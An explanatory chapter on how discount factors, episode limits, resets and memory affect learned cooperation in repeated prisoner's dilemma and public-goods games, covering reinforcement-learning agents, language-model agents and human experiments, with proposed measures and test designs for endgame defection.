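In reinforcement learning, an agent tries moves, receives a number called the reward after each one, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led to more reward. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the reward is usually the points from the round. The agent also credits each move with the rewards that follow it, multiplying each reward by the discount factor, γ, once for every round of delay. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 3 points in the next round counts as 2.7.

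If every round pays 1 point forever, the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), by the same reasoning as for the expected length of a game that stops at random. At γ = 0.9 the total is 10, the same as for ten undiscounted rounds, so researchers call 1/(1 − γ) the effective horizon. It is 2.5 rounds at γ = 0.6, 25 at 0.96 and 100 at 0.99. Rounds beyond the horizon still count, and at γ = 0.9 those after the tenth carry 35% of the total weight.

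Many algorithms learn before the later rewards arrive by estimating the discounted reward that will follow from each situation. After each move, they adjust the estimate toward the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next situation, which is called bootstrapping. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and γ is 0.9. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.9), or 30. If the agent has just defected, the partner will defect next, so the agent's best plan is to cooperate for 0 points and return to mutual cooperation. That plan is worth 0.9 × 30, or 27. Defecting on a cooperating partner is therefore worth 5 + 0.9 × 27, or 29.3, slightly less than 30, so the agent learns to cooperate.

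*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works out the same case at γ = 0.6, where steady cooperation is worth 7.5 and alternating between defection and cooperation is worth 7.8, so the agent learns to alternate. Tit-for-tat punishes a defection for only one round, so it sustains cooperation only when γ is at least two-thirds, compared with one-half for grim trigger. Garrido-Merchán warns that an experiment finding defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may have measured the grim-trigger threshold instead of a property of the learning algorithm.

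### Discounting, stopping and cutting

Papers often use one symbol, or one word such as "horizon", for three different things:

- The discount factor, γ, is a training setting. A developer can change it without changing the game.
- The continuation probability, δ, is a fact about the game. It determines how often another round really follows.
- The time limit is the step at which the training program cuts an episode and starts a new one. It may be a rule of the game, as in a ten-round test, or only a convenience that gives the agent more varied experience.

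A player who maximizes expected points treats the continuation probability δ as a discount factor. A learning algorithm can also apply its own discount factor γ, which gives a reward one round later a weight of γ × δ. With γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.75, the weight is 0.45, so grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation, even though each number alone is above the threshold of one-half. Readers therefore need both numbers to work out the agent's incentives.

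The discount factor also applies to each step of the program, which need not be a round. In a game where two agents walk around a grid collecting coins, an effective horizon of 25 moves may cover only a few chances to cooperate. A discount factor stated in a prompt changes only the description of the game. Zhu and colleagues gave language models values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 this way, without training them.

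### What an agent learns from the last round

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a program should handle a time limit. If the task really ends at the limit, the program should treat the limit as a true end and show the agent how much time is left. If the limit is only a convenience, the program should bootstrap there, adding the estimated value of the rounds that would have followed. A common mistake is to treat the limit as a true end without showing the agent the time left.

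The table applies these choices to a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, with γ = 0.9 and mutual cooperation in the first nine rounds. It shows the credit each move receives in round ten.

| Treatment of the cut | Cooperate in round ten | Defect in round ten |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the value beyond it | 3 + 0.9 × 30 = 30 | 5 + 0.9 × 27 = 29.3 |
| True end, time left shown | 3 | 5 |
| True end, time left hidden | 3, averaged with the credit from earlier rounds | 5, averaged with the credit from earlier rounds |

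Under the first treatment, round ten is like any other round, so the agent learns to play an endless game even though every training game stops after ten rounds. Under the second, defection in round ten earns 2 more points, so the agent can learn to defect in that round alone. If the partner is also learning and can count rounds, both will learn to defect in round ten. Each then earns more by defecting in round nine, so training can reproduce the steps of backward induction without either agent reasoning about the other.

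An agent that cannot tell round ten from round five cannot learn to defect only in the last round. If it sees only the previous round's moves, it must follow the same rule after mutual cooperation in rounds two through ten. Defecting would gain 2 points in the last round but would provoke retaliation in the earlier ones. Against tit-for-tat, its best fixed rule of this kind is to cooperate throughout, which earns 30 points. Its cooperation in round ten is therefore not evidence that it would pass up a gain it could recognize.

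Pardo and colleagues built an even simpler task with the same structure. An agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump into a trap, earning 1 point for the jump and losing 1 point at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that knows the time can learn this, but one that doesn't can do no better than never jumping.

An episode limit can still affect an agent that cannot tell which round it is in, and very short training games can teach such an agent to defect. An agent that cooperates throughout a ten-round game encounters "both cooperated last round" nine times, and the game ends after one of them. A bootstrapping algorithm therefore learns values as if the game had a 1/9 chance of ending each time. In a three-round game the chance is one-half, which can make cooperation unprofitable. With γ = 0.9, cooperating throughout three rounds against tit-for-tat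 earns a discounted 8.1 points. Defecting first and then alternating between cooperation and defection earns 9.1, and an agent that remembers only one round can follow that rule.

The agent may also be able to infer how much time remains. Pardo and colleagues point out that elapsed time is enough if the limit never changes, and that other observations may be correlated with time. In a repeated game, the agent can track time from the list of past moves or a running score. Even an agent that sees only the previous round can recognize round one, because no moves came before it, so in a two-round game it could learn to defect in the second.

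In their experiments, a simulated one-legged robot that knew the time left in 300-step episodes learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which gained distance but would have made it fall if the episode had continued. When the program bootstrapped at the cut instead, a robot trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The robot had no partner, so these results don't measure cooperation, but the final dive is much like endgame defection.

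### The settings in work on learned cooperation

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA. An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment, while a LOLA agent also considers how its own behavior will change the partner's next learning step, which researchers call opponent shaping. For the prisoner's dilemma, the team set the discount factor γ to 0.96 because cooperation was known to require a long horizon.

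Each agent was defined by the same five probabilities that Pal and colleagues use to describe a strategy, so it could not count rounds. In the main version, the program calculated the exact discounted total for an endless game, so there was no last round. Each agent scored −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat.

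Several later studies kept this design. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) also uses γ = 0.96 and five probabilities, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) uses five probabilities in a game with an indefinite number of rounds. Others switched to fixed lengths. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) uses finite games and notes that earlier research used the infinite version. *Best Response Shaping* (2024) uses six rounds and an agent that observes only the last moves. The agent trains against a search program that tries possible sequences of its own moves. If the search reaches round six, it will find that defecting there carries no penalty, so the program can exploit an ending that the agent cannot anticipate.

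More recent work applies these methods to language models by adjusting their weights as they play. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained copies of Google's small Gemma 2 model on 20-round games without discounting (γ = 1). An ordinary learner's prompt contained only the rules and the last round's moves. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families on ten-round games with γ = 0.9. The prompts included all earlier rounds, so a model could count them.

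| Study | γ | Rounds per training game | Can an ordinary learner count rounds? | Ordinary learners' average | Mutual defection pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foerster and colleagues | 0.96 | No end | No | −1.98 | −2 |
| Garcia Segura and colleagues | 1 | 20 | No | 1.00 | 1 |
| Piche and colleagues | 0.9 | 10 | Yes | 1.0 | 1 |

Ordinary learners ended in almost constant defection in all three studies. Unraveling could explain this in the ten-round games, but not in the endless game, where the agents had an effective horizon of 25 rounds. A high γ makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but does not guarantee that the learning method will reach it.

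Ordinary learning sometimes produces cooperation. In *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), a basic learning algorithm playing against itself could reach cooperation with a discount factor (γ) of only 0.6. It did so more often when it learned in small steps and seldom tried random moves. A trained agent's cooperation rate therefore depends on these learning settings as well as on γ and the ending.

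### Cooperation in a last round that the agent could identify

Piche and colleagues also trained models with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that needs little enough compute to use on large models. In most runs the agents learned to reciprocate, and in one set of prisoner's dilemma runs they averaged 2.96 points a round. Every training game ended after ten rounds and the models could count them, but the agents probably did not regularly both defect in the last round. If they had done so in every game, their average could not have exceeded 2.8.

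The training method may explain this. It rates each move partly by how much the move helps the partner, multiplied by how well the agent's earlier moves turned out. After a good run, this term favors helping the partner. Because the term depends on earlier rounds, it still applies in the last round, when the fear of retaliation is gone. An agent trained this way may cooperate to the end because the training rule rewarded reciprocity directly, which would make it more like the resilient cooperators in the experiment by Mao and colleagues than like a player who failed to notice the ending.

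### Studies that changed one setting

In a footnote to *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche and colleagues report no difference between training on games of fixed length and games of random length. They give no figures, and the result is hard to interpret. Ordinary learners defect almost all the time in the fixed games, so a change of ending could hardly make them defect more. For the agents that learned to reciprocate, an overall average could miss a small change in round ten.

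While testing something else, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two ordinary learners a running count of each outcome in the current game, which it could add up to work out the round number. Both agents still ended in constant defection, so again the ending could not lower cooperation any further.

In the same study, the researchers trained two agents with different horizons. They trained one, the "shaper", to maximize its total over five successive 20-round games, and gave it a summary of the earlier games. Its partner learned after each game to maximize its total for a single game. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10. A longer horizon therefore doesn't necessarily make an agent more cooperative, and it can give the agent time to teach its partner to accept exploitation.

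Evidence on γ itself comes mostly from simpler agents. In *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), agents that learn from rewards and from each other's reputations cooperated much more as γ rose, with the learning rate fixed at 0.1. With γ fixed at 0.9, faster learning reduced cooperation. A 2022 simulation study, *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that γ and the payoffs together help predict when learners will cooperate. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) found a similar effect without changing γ. Agents with more neighbors can expect fewer rounds in a row against the same strategy, which makes defection more attractive, much as a lower γ does.

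### From short games to longer ones

Agents that learn to defect in short games might also defect in longer ones. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) studied this in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, using groups of four language models. The final game was always a ten-round public-goods game in which each player received 20 tokens per round. The rules were the same as Teo's, except that players could also spend 1 token to take 3 from another player.

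Some groups first played a curriculum of three-round games: a two-player prisoner's dilemma, a four-player version and a public-goods game without punishment. The prompts for both prisoner's dilemmas showed how many rounds remained. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 read the record and wrote a strategic lesson, which the researchers added to the prompts for the next game.

| Preparation | Average total in the final game |
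|---|---|
| None | 211.7 |
| Three-round public-goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three short games, in scrambled order | 182.0 |
| All three short games, in order | 153.6 |
| All three short games, with neutral lessons | 251.1 |

The full curriculum reduced earnings by 27.4%. One model cited the lessons from the earlier games to justify defecting at once. Madmoun and Lahlou found this "learned pessimism" in 62% of the explanations they examined, but in fewer than 5% when the lessons were neutral, such as advice to consider the options carefully.

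Defection alone cannot explain the fall in earnings. A group that contributes nothing and punishes nobody earns 200 tokens per player over ten rounds, and contributions can only raise that average. Average earnings of 153.6 tokens therefore mean that punishment reduced earnings by at least 46 tokens per player. The groups with the full curriculum stopped contributing sooner, but earnings are a poor measure of how much sooner.

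The experiment also left the models' weights unchanged, and only the written lessons carried over from one game to the next. The neutral-lesson groups had played the short games, but they therefore took almost nothing from them into the last one. The results show that advice drawn from short games can make models more pessimistic in a longer game, but they don't show that training on short games has the same effect.

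The closest comparison between a short game and a long one comes from the group that prepared with only the three-round public-goods game. It earned 6% less than the unprepared groups, a difference that could be due to chance with 30 games in each condition. No group received lessons from long games, so the larger drop after the full curriculum could come from the choice of games rather than their length. Madmoun and Lahlou acknowledge that starting with games that reward coordination might have had a different effect, and leave fine-tuning to future work.

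Garcia Segura and colleagues did change the weights, training their agents on 20-round games. The agents performed similarly in games of other lengths, which suggests that habits learned at one length, including defection between ordinary learners, can persist at another. But those learners saw only the previous round's moves, so they had no way to adjust to a new length. A model that can read the number of rounds in its prompt might adjust. Testing this would require training copies of it on short and long games, then comparing them at both lengths.

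## Resets, memory and rematching between episodes

A ten-round game is often one of many that an agent plays. If the same partner returns and remembers that the agent defected in round ten, it can retaliate in round one of the next game. The last round is therefore final only if nothing that matters to the agent carries over to later games.

### What can carry over

The reset convention is the rule for what agents remember and whom they meet when a new episode begins. The table shows how each part affects whether a partner can punish a defection in the last round.

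| | Punishment remains possible | Punishment is no longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | The same two agents meet again | Each agent gets a new partner who knows nothing of the last game |
| Memory | The partner remembers the last game | The partner starts with an empty memory, even if it is the same agent |
| Reputation | New partners see a record of past moves | New partners see no record |
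| Score | Points from every game count toward the agent's goal | Only the current game counts, so later retaliation costs the agent nothing |

The effect of rematching depends on what agents remember or can see of earlier games. If agents lose their memory between games, repeat partners are effectively strangers, so starting every game with a fresh prompt removes the threat of later punishment even if the same two models play each time. A new partner that can see an agent's record can punish the agent much as an old partner would.

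*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of social behavior in language models, instructs each model to maximize its total score "over the episode". A partner could retaliate in the next episode, but the lost points would not count toward that goal.

A visible record of past play makes punishment possible. But in *Observability of Partners' Past Play and Cooperation*, an experiment with people, Kamei, Kobayashi and Tse found that information about reputations may not raise cooperation by itself. They estimate that some players always defect, whether or not they can see a record.

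A permanent record could even prevent cooperation from developing. In *Play it Again*, Kamei and Putterman (2013) studied people who played a series of finite games and could choose their partners. Someone who did not see the value of a good reputation at first might be stuck with a bad one, whereas erasing the record would have let them reform. But when cooperation paid well and information was good, they found that people invested more in a cooperative reputation over time.

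### Five-round games with an 80% chance of another

Suppose two agents play five-round games with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They know that each game ends after round five and that they will play another game together with probability 0.8. Both remember every move and want the highest total over all their games.

Two agents have cooperated so far, and one considers defecting in round five, which would gain it 2 points immediately. The expected number of later games is 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 4, and any later loss depends on how the partner responds.

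| Partner's response | Expected loss | Net result of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates as if nothing had happened | 0 | +2 |
| Defects in round one of the next game, then cooperates again | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | −0.4 |
| Defects throughout the next game, then cooperates again | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | −6 |
| Defects in every later game | 4 × 10 = 40 | −38 |

The second response is tit-for-tat carried over from one game to the next. The defector can restore cooperation by accepting 0 points instead of 3 in one round. Under the last two responses, the defector's best option during the punishment is to defect too, which earns 5 points a game instead of 15.

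The last response is grim trigger carried over between games. Against it, defecting in round five raises an agent's expected payoff only if the chance of another game is below one-sixth. Against tit-for-tat, the threshold is two-thirds. Defecting earlier is even less attractive, because the partner can also retaliate within the current game.

Two agents can therefore have good reason to cooperate in a round they know is the last of its game. But if they knew they would play exactly five games, the average here, they would know that round 25 was the last overall, and backward induction could start from it.

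Changing partners weakens the threat of retaliation. Suppose the experimenter draws each new partner at random from 20 agents, and only the exploited agent retaliates, by defecting whenever it meets the defector again. The defector still expects four more games, but on average only 0.2 of them will be with that agent. The expected loss is then 2 points, the same as the gain from defecting. In a larger pool, the expected loss would be smaller than the gain.

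### When people unexpectedly play again

The agents in this example expect they may play again. Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, studied what people do when another game comes as a surprise. In each round of a public-goods game, five people received 50 tokens each. Keeping a token earned a person one cent, while contributing it earned every member of the group half a cent.

Some people stayed in the same group for ten rounds (partner matching), while a computer reshuffled the others after every round (stranger matching). Partners contributed less than strangers, with an average of 16.6 tokens compared with 20.7. In round ten, 70% of partners contributed nothing, compared with 42.5% of strangers. If people contribute to build a reputation, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues, partners should have contributed more than strangers.

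In the second of two sessions, Andreoni then announced that there was time for ten more rounds. Contributions recovered, a result known as the restart effect. Partners' average contribution in round 11 was only 0.2 tokens below its level in round one, and their contributions in the next two rounds also resembled those at the start of the first game. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 but fell to 5.3 by round 13, when Andreoni stopped the experiment for lack of money.

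If contributions had fallen only because people had learned that contributing loses money, a restart should not have raised contributions again. Only 15 partners took part in the restart, but later studies also found that restarts affected partners more than strangers.

The difference between partners and strangers within the first game has replicated less consistently. *Partners and strangers revisited* (Croson, 1996) repeated the experiment with groups of four and found that partners contributed more. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) reviewed 13 such comparisons. Strangers contributed more in four, partners contributed more in five, and the other four showed no difference. Strangers' contributions also tended to vary more from person to person, which might explain why the results conflict. An experimenter who changes partners to remove the incentive to build a reputation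 therefore can't predict from this evidence whether cooperation will rise or fall.

Contributions can recover even when the old group does not return. Chaudhuri (2018), in *Belief Heterogeneity and the Restart Effect in a Public Goods Game*, put people into new groups at each restart and kept those groups fixed until the next one. Contributions rose from 22.3% of tokens in round 10 to 67.7% in round 11. When Chaudhuri also asked people what they expected others to contribute, the rise was smaller, from 25.2% to 38.6%. Their answers suggested that the restart had made them more optimistic, especially those who had been optimistic at the start. Among strangers, the restart had no significant effect.

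Burton-Chellew, in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, argues that the restart effect does not show concern for others. The effect disappears when groupmates can't see contributions and so can't respond to them, as expected if people contribute to encourage others to contribute. But it still occurs among people who know they are playing with computers programmed to copy human decisions, which suggests some of them misunderstand the game.

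The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group repaid a shared loan in monthly installments, and if it failed to repay in full, every member lost access to future loans. The share of each installment that groups paid on time fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month during a loan and rose by 4.24 points when a new loan began. The decline was faster after each restart.

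These borrowers had a reason to cooperate to the end of each loan because the lender set no limit on the number of loans and could refuse the next one. Sabin and colleagues found that payments often rose in the final months of a loan, the opposite of endgame defection. They attribute the longer decline to fading motivation. In interviews, borrowers described becoming "relaxed" or "tired of paying". Staff reminded the groups of their responsibilities before each new loan, so the reminder may have contributed as much to the recovery as the fresh start did.

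### Anonymous histories in groups of language models

Selten and Stoecker found that people learn to defect earlier as they repeat ten-round games. Jung and colleagues looked for the same change in groups of five copies of a language model. In each episode, every agent played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with each of the other four. The prompt gave the exact number of rounds, the moves so far, and information about earlier episodes, without identifying the partners from those episodes. An agent could therefore learn how others tended to play but could not retaliate against a particular agent for its moves in an earlier episode.

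The groups showed no clear drift toward earlier defection. Many of these agents defected at random early on or switched back and forth, whereas people often cooperate up to some round and then defect to the end. This irregular play makes the average first-defection round hard to interpret.

The paper gives two different descriptions of the history that agents received, and the difference affects what they could have learned. According to the main text, agents received only total counts of past cooperation and defection, but the prompt template in the appendix lists the moves of each past match in order. An agent that saw the ordered moves could notice that its partners tend to defect in round ten, and so plan to defect in round nine. An agent that saw only the totals could become more pessimistic about its partners but could not learn when they defect.

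Jung and colleagues also tested whether cooperative agents could keep cooperation from collapsing, as resilient cooperators did in the human experiment by Mao and colleagues. They told two of the five agents to cooperate by default, forgive quickly and not exploit the final rounds. The table compares the behavior of the other three agents with that of agents in groups without such cooperators.

| Model | Type | Change in cooperation, percentage points | Change in first-defection round |
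|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Reasoning | +14.2 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | Reasoning | +11.8 | +0.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Reasoning | +0.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | −11.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Chat | −8.9 | −2.9 |

The cooperators helped only the reasoning models, and only two of the three by much. Even in those models, the improvement may not have spread from one match to another. Half of each ordinary agent's partners were now cooperators, so an agent that reciprocated would cooperate more in those matches even if it remembered nothing from earlier episodes. Results for matches between two ordinary agents would show whether cooperation had spread.

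The added cooperators also cooperated less in these mixed groups than in groups made up entirely of cooperators, by 3.5 percentage points for Qwen and 23.5 for Gemma. All five models were small, so larger models might learn more from the same histories.

### How much of the past a model sees

Experimenters can also limit memory within a game by showing a model only the most recent rounds. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of rounds shown from 0 to 80 in games of up to 500 rounds. They told the models that another round was very likely (99%, for example) and asked them to aim for long-term rewards. The table shows cooperation rates (%) in the prisoner's dilemma for four of the seven models.

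| Model | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.0 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.7 | 100 | 96.9 | 93.6 | 95.5 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 20.6 |

Like Llama, the other three models cooperated in about half of rounds or fewer when they had no history, and in every round when they had any. An agent must remember at least one round to reciprocate, and one is enough for tit-for-tat. For GPT-OSS-20B, however, longer histories almost eliminated cooperation.

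Liu and colleagues report that, across four games, a longer history reduced cooperation in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. Some of these declines were small, such as Mistral's fall from 37.8% to 34.8% in a game about trust. Others were much larger, and the contents of the history seem to have caused them. When the researchers replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented records of mutual cooperation, cooperation largely recovered, although the prompt still showed 80 rounds. Clearing an agent's memory might therefore help restore cooperation by removing the record of old defections, even though the agent could then no longer punish them.

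Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found an even sharper decline in cooperation with much shorter memories. They placed 100 agents, all running Gemini 2.0 Flash, on a plane where they could move around and play the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbors. Each agent remembered up to three past interactions with each partner, even after the partner had moved away. Cooperation fell from 90% with no memory to 26% with one remembered interaction and 8% with three.

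The agents without memory could still see whether each neighbor was currently cooperating. The program also reversed 3% of moves at random, and agents with memory could hold the resulting accidental defections against their neighbors. The result also depended on the agents' assigned personalities. Hishiki and colleagues found that cooperation mostly survived without them.

A short window can also keep an agent from identifying its partner's strategy. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, a reasoning model played 30 rounds but saw only the latest ten. Suppose it defects on a grim-trigger partner in round 8 and both defect from round 9 onward. By round 19 the window contains only mutual defection, as it would with a partner that always defects. If the model makes the same mistake about a tit-for-tat partner, it can miss the chance to restore cooperation,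 which could take only a single cooperative move. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for constant defection and kept defecting.

### What an agent cannot learn after a reset

These window studies varied memory within a continuing game, so they don't show how models' behavior would change over a series of games with known endings. In people, the unraveling of cooperation over such a series depends on remembering when earlier partners defected.

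A language model that starts each game with an empty context and fixed weights cannot learn this way. It may still defect in the last round because it reasons backward from the announced ending or has absorbed the idea from its training text. But its hundredth game is no different from its first, apart from chance and differences between partners. If the round in which it first defects stays stable over 100 such games, that does not show that the model resists unraveling. The right comparison is with people playing their first game.

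Training can carry lessons from one episode to the next even when the context is empty, because it changes the model's weights. Written notes can do the same without training. In Madmoun and Lahlou's experiment, for example, lessons from short games made models more pessimistic. But notes could teach a model to defect earlier in each game only if they recorded when its partners defected.

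## Measures and test designs that separate the ending from the disposition

An agent that defects only in the last round has a cooperation rate of 80% in a five-round game, 90% in a ten-round game and 98% in a 50-round game, even though its strategy is the same in all three. An agent that defects only in the last k rounds of an H-round game has a cooperation rate of 1 − k/H.

| Agent | H = 5 | H = 10 | H = 50 |
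|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in the last round | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Defects in the last three rounds | 40% | 70% | 94% |
| Defects at random in one round in ten | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Suppose one team tests the last-round defector over five rounds and reports 80% cooperation, while another tests the three-round defector over 50 rounds and reports 94%. A reader who compares the two studies will rank the agents in the wrong order. Using the same length for every agent does not fully solve the problem, because the random defector ranks first of the three at five rounds and last at 50.

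Testing each agent at two episode lengths helps distinguish one that defects only in the last round from one that defects at random. When the game is lengthened from 10 to 50 rounds, the last-round defector still defects once per game, while the random defector goes from one defection to five.

### Measures that keep the timing

Suppose an agent plays four games that it knows will last six rounds.

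| Game | Agent's moves | Partner's moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C C C C C D | C C C C C C |
| 2 | C C C D D D | C C D D D D |
| 3 | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| 4 | C C D C C D | C D C C C C |

The agent cooperates in 18 of 24 rounds, or 75%. Four other measures reveal much more about its strategy.

| Measure | What to count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First-round cooperation | Games in which the agent cooperates in round one | 4 of 4 |
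| Last-round cooperation after mutual cooperation | Of the games in which both cooperated in round five, those in which the agent cooperates in round six | 1 of 3 |
| First-defection round | The round in which the agent first defects | 6, 4, none, 3 |
| Response to a partner's defection | Of the rounds just after a partner's defection, those in which the agent cooperates | 0 of 4 |

Before the last round, the agent cooperated all 13 times that its partner had just cooperated. It played tit-for-tat until round six, when it usually defected.

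The round in which an agent first defects should be recorded along with which player defected first. In games 2 and 4 the agent was retaliating, so only game 1 shows when it would defect unprovoked.

Last-round cooperation should be measured only in games where both players were still cooperating just before, because in other games cooperation has already collapsed. Over all four games, the agent's cooperation falls by 50 percentage points between rounds five and six, from three games to one. In the three games where both players were still cooperating, it falls by 67 points. Affonso's endgame measure subtracts round-nine cooperation from round-ten cooperation but pools over opponents, so it mixes games where both players were still cooperating with games where cooperation had already collapsed. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports cooperation in final-round decisions instead of a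 whole-game average, which shows behavior at the end more clearly but does not separate defections that began in the final round from those that began earlier.

The right condition depends on the game. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a ten-round game in which language models pay into a shared pool with a target of 120 units. Qwen3-235B paid 2 units in nearly every decision up to round nine and nothing in 95% of round-ten decisions, so its groups usually fell just short. When the researchers replaced each round-ten payment with the same player's round-nine payment, every group reached the target. Claude Haiku 4.5 also often paid nothing in round ten, but mostly when the pool had already reached the target. Counting last-round zeros would classify both models as endgame defectors.

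Two cooperative agents may never defect, so an experimenter may have to force a defection to measure the response to it. In a game between two firms, Yao and colleagues made one firm overproduce in round six, and the other raised its output from the cooperative 3.75 units to 5. When they made the first firm cut its output sharply in round seven, the other went back to 3.75. If the agents know when the game ends, the forced defection should come well before then, because retaliation near the end is hard to tell from endgame defection.

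### Defections that a short game hides

A game that stops early can hide a defection that would have come later. Statisticians call this censoring. Suppose an agent plans to defect for the first time in round 12, and the chance of another round after each one is δ = 0.9. Only 31% of games reach round 12, so the agent appears fully cooperative in the other 69%.

Researchers must also decide how to score a game without a defection. Jung and colleagues record it as H + 1, so an agent that never defects scores 11 in a ten-round game and 51 in a 50-round game. The average first-defection round then depends on the length of the game even if the agent behaves the same way at every length. Researchers can avoid this by separately reporting the share of games without a defection.

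When games stop at random, it is better to measure defection round by round, counting only the games that are still running and in which the agent has not yet defected. Suppose an agent plays 20 games and never defects in the first four rounds. Ten games stop after round four, and in round five the agent defects in five of the other ten. It has defected in 25% of all the games, but in 50% of those that reached round five. The 50% figure is the better estimate of how often it would defect by round five if no game stopped earlier.

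This method assumes that games stop for reasons unrelated to the agent's plans. A random ending decided by a dice roll meets this assumption. A partner's defection may not, because the partner may be responding to how the agent has played. Defection by a partner can also hide the agent's plan, as it did in almost a third of Selten and Stoecker's cases. A scripted partner that never defects first removes this problem. Block random termination reduces censoring by random endings, because the experimenter sees every round of a block even if the game ended partway through.

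### The same history with and without a future

The most direct way to isolate the ending is to show an agent the same history twice and change only the stated number of rounds. Both prompts might list nine rounds of mutual cooperation, with the current round labeled "round 10 of 10" in one and "round 10 of 20" in the other. The endgame effect is the cooperation rate when more rounds will follow, minus the rate in the final round. If an agent cooperates in 95 of 100 answers to the "10 of 20" prompt and 30 of 100 answers to the "10 of 10" prompt, the effect is 65 percentage points.

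Researchers should report the cooperation rate in each condition as well as the difference between the two. A difference of zero could come from an agent that cooperates whether or not more rounds will follow, or from one that always defects.

The same method can measure how early an agent starts to defect. The experimenter keeps the nine-round history and changes the total to 11, 12 or 13 rounds. An agent that takes only the first step of backward induction will defect in round 10 of 10 and cooperate in round 10 of 11. An agent that defects in the last three rounds will also defect in round 10 of 11 and round 10 of 12. No game has to run to its end, so there is no censoring.

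Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, used a similar method with people, as Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey describes. In each pair, one player moved first. The second player gave four answers in every round, one for each combination of the first player's move (cooperate or defect) and whether the game would continue or end. Only the answer that matched what happened counted. The answers separated players who returned cooperation only if the game would continue from those who also returned it in the last round.

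When both players choose at once, an agent may defect in the last round only because it expects its partner to defect. This ambiguity affects most tests of AI agents, and having the agent move second removes it. A version of the paired prompts in which the partner has already cooperated in the current round would show whether that expectation explains the defection.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *The Memory Curse*, applied the paired method to language models. It gave models identical records of past play, then described either a final round or a 99% chance of another round. The models' choices depended on which future the prompt described. Some records came from earlier games and others were invented. Real records have an advantage because an invented record of cooperation would not match the usual behavior of an agent that always defects.

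The words "final round" might also change a model's answers through association, without any reasoning about incentives. Experimenters can check this by describing the ending in several ways, and by adding a sentence unrelated to the ending to see how much any change of text alters the answers.

### Crossing length, disclosure and memory

Paired prompts isolate the effect of the ending at one point in a game. An experimenter can test every combination of length, disclosure and memory to learn how they affect a whole game. The design below has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 conditions.

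| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Length | 10 or 40 rounds |
| Disclosure | Known horizon, hidden horizon or random termination |
| Memory | The last two rounds, or every round so far |

With random termination, continuation probabilities of δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.975 give average lengths of 10 and 40 rounds, which match fixed games of those lengths. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* used this kind of matching. Every prompt should show the round number. Otherwise, an agent that sees only two past rounds would also lose count, and a change in its play could come from either the limited history or the missing round number.

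Games in which agents do not know the length serve as a control for games in which they do. Suppose cooperation falls from 90% in round nine to 40% in round ten when agents know the length, and from 90% to 80% when they do not. Ten points of the fall would have happened anyway, so knowing the length accounts for 40 of the 50 points.

Test designs need to account for memory because it can affect cooperation as much as the ending does. Liu and colleagues tested models in games with a stated 99% chance of another round. Averaged over seven model families and six games, showing 40 past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by about 1 point in models with only basic training on text, 8 points after training on example answers, and 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. A study that gives its models a longer history in open-ended games than in fixed-length ones could mistake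 the effect of memory for an effect of the ending.

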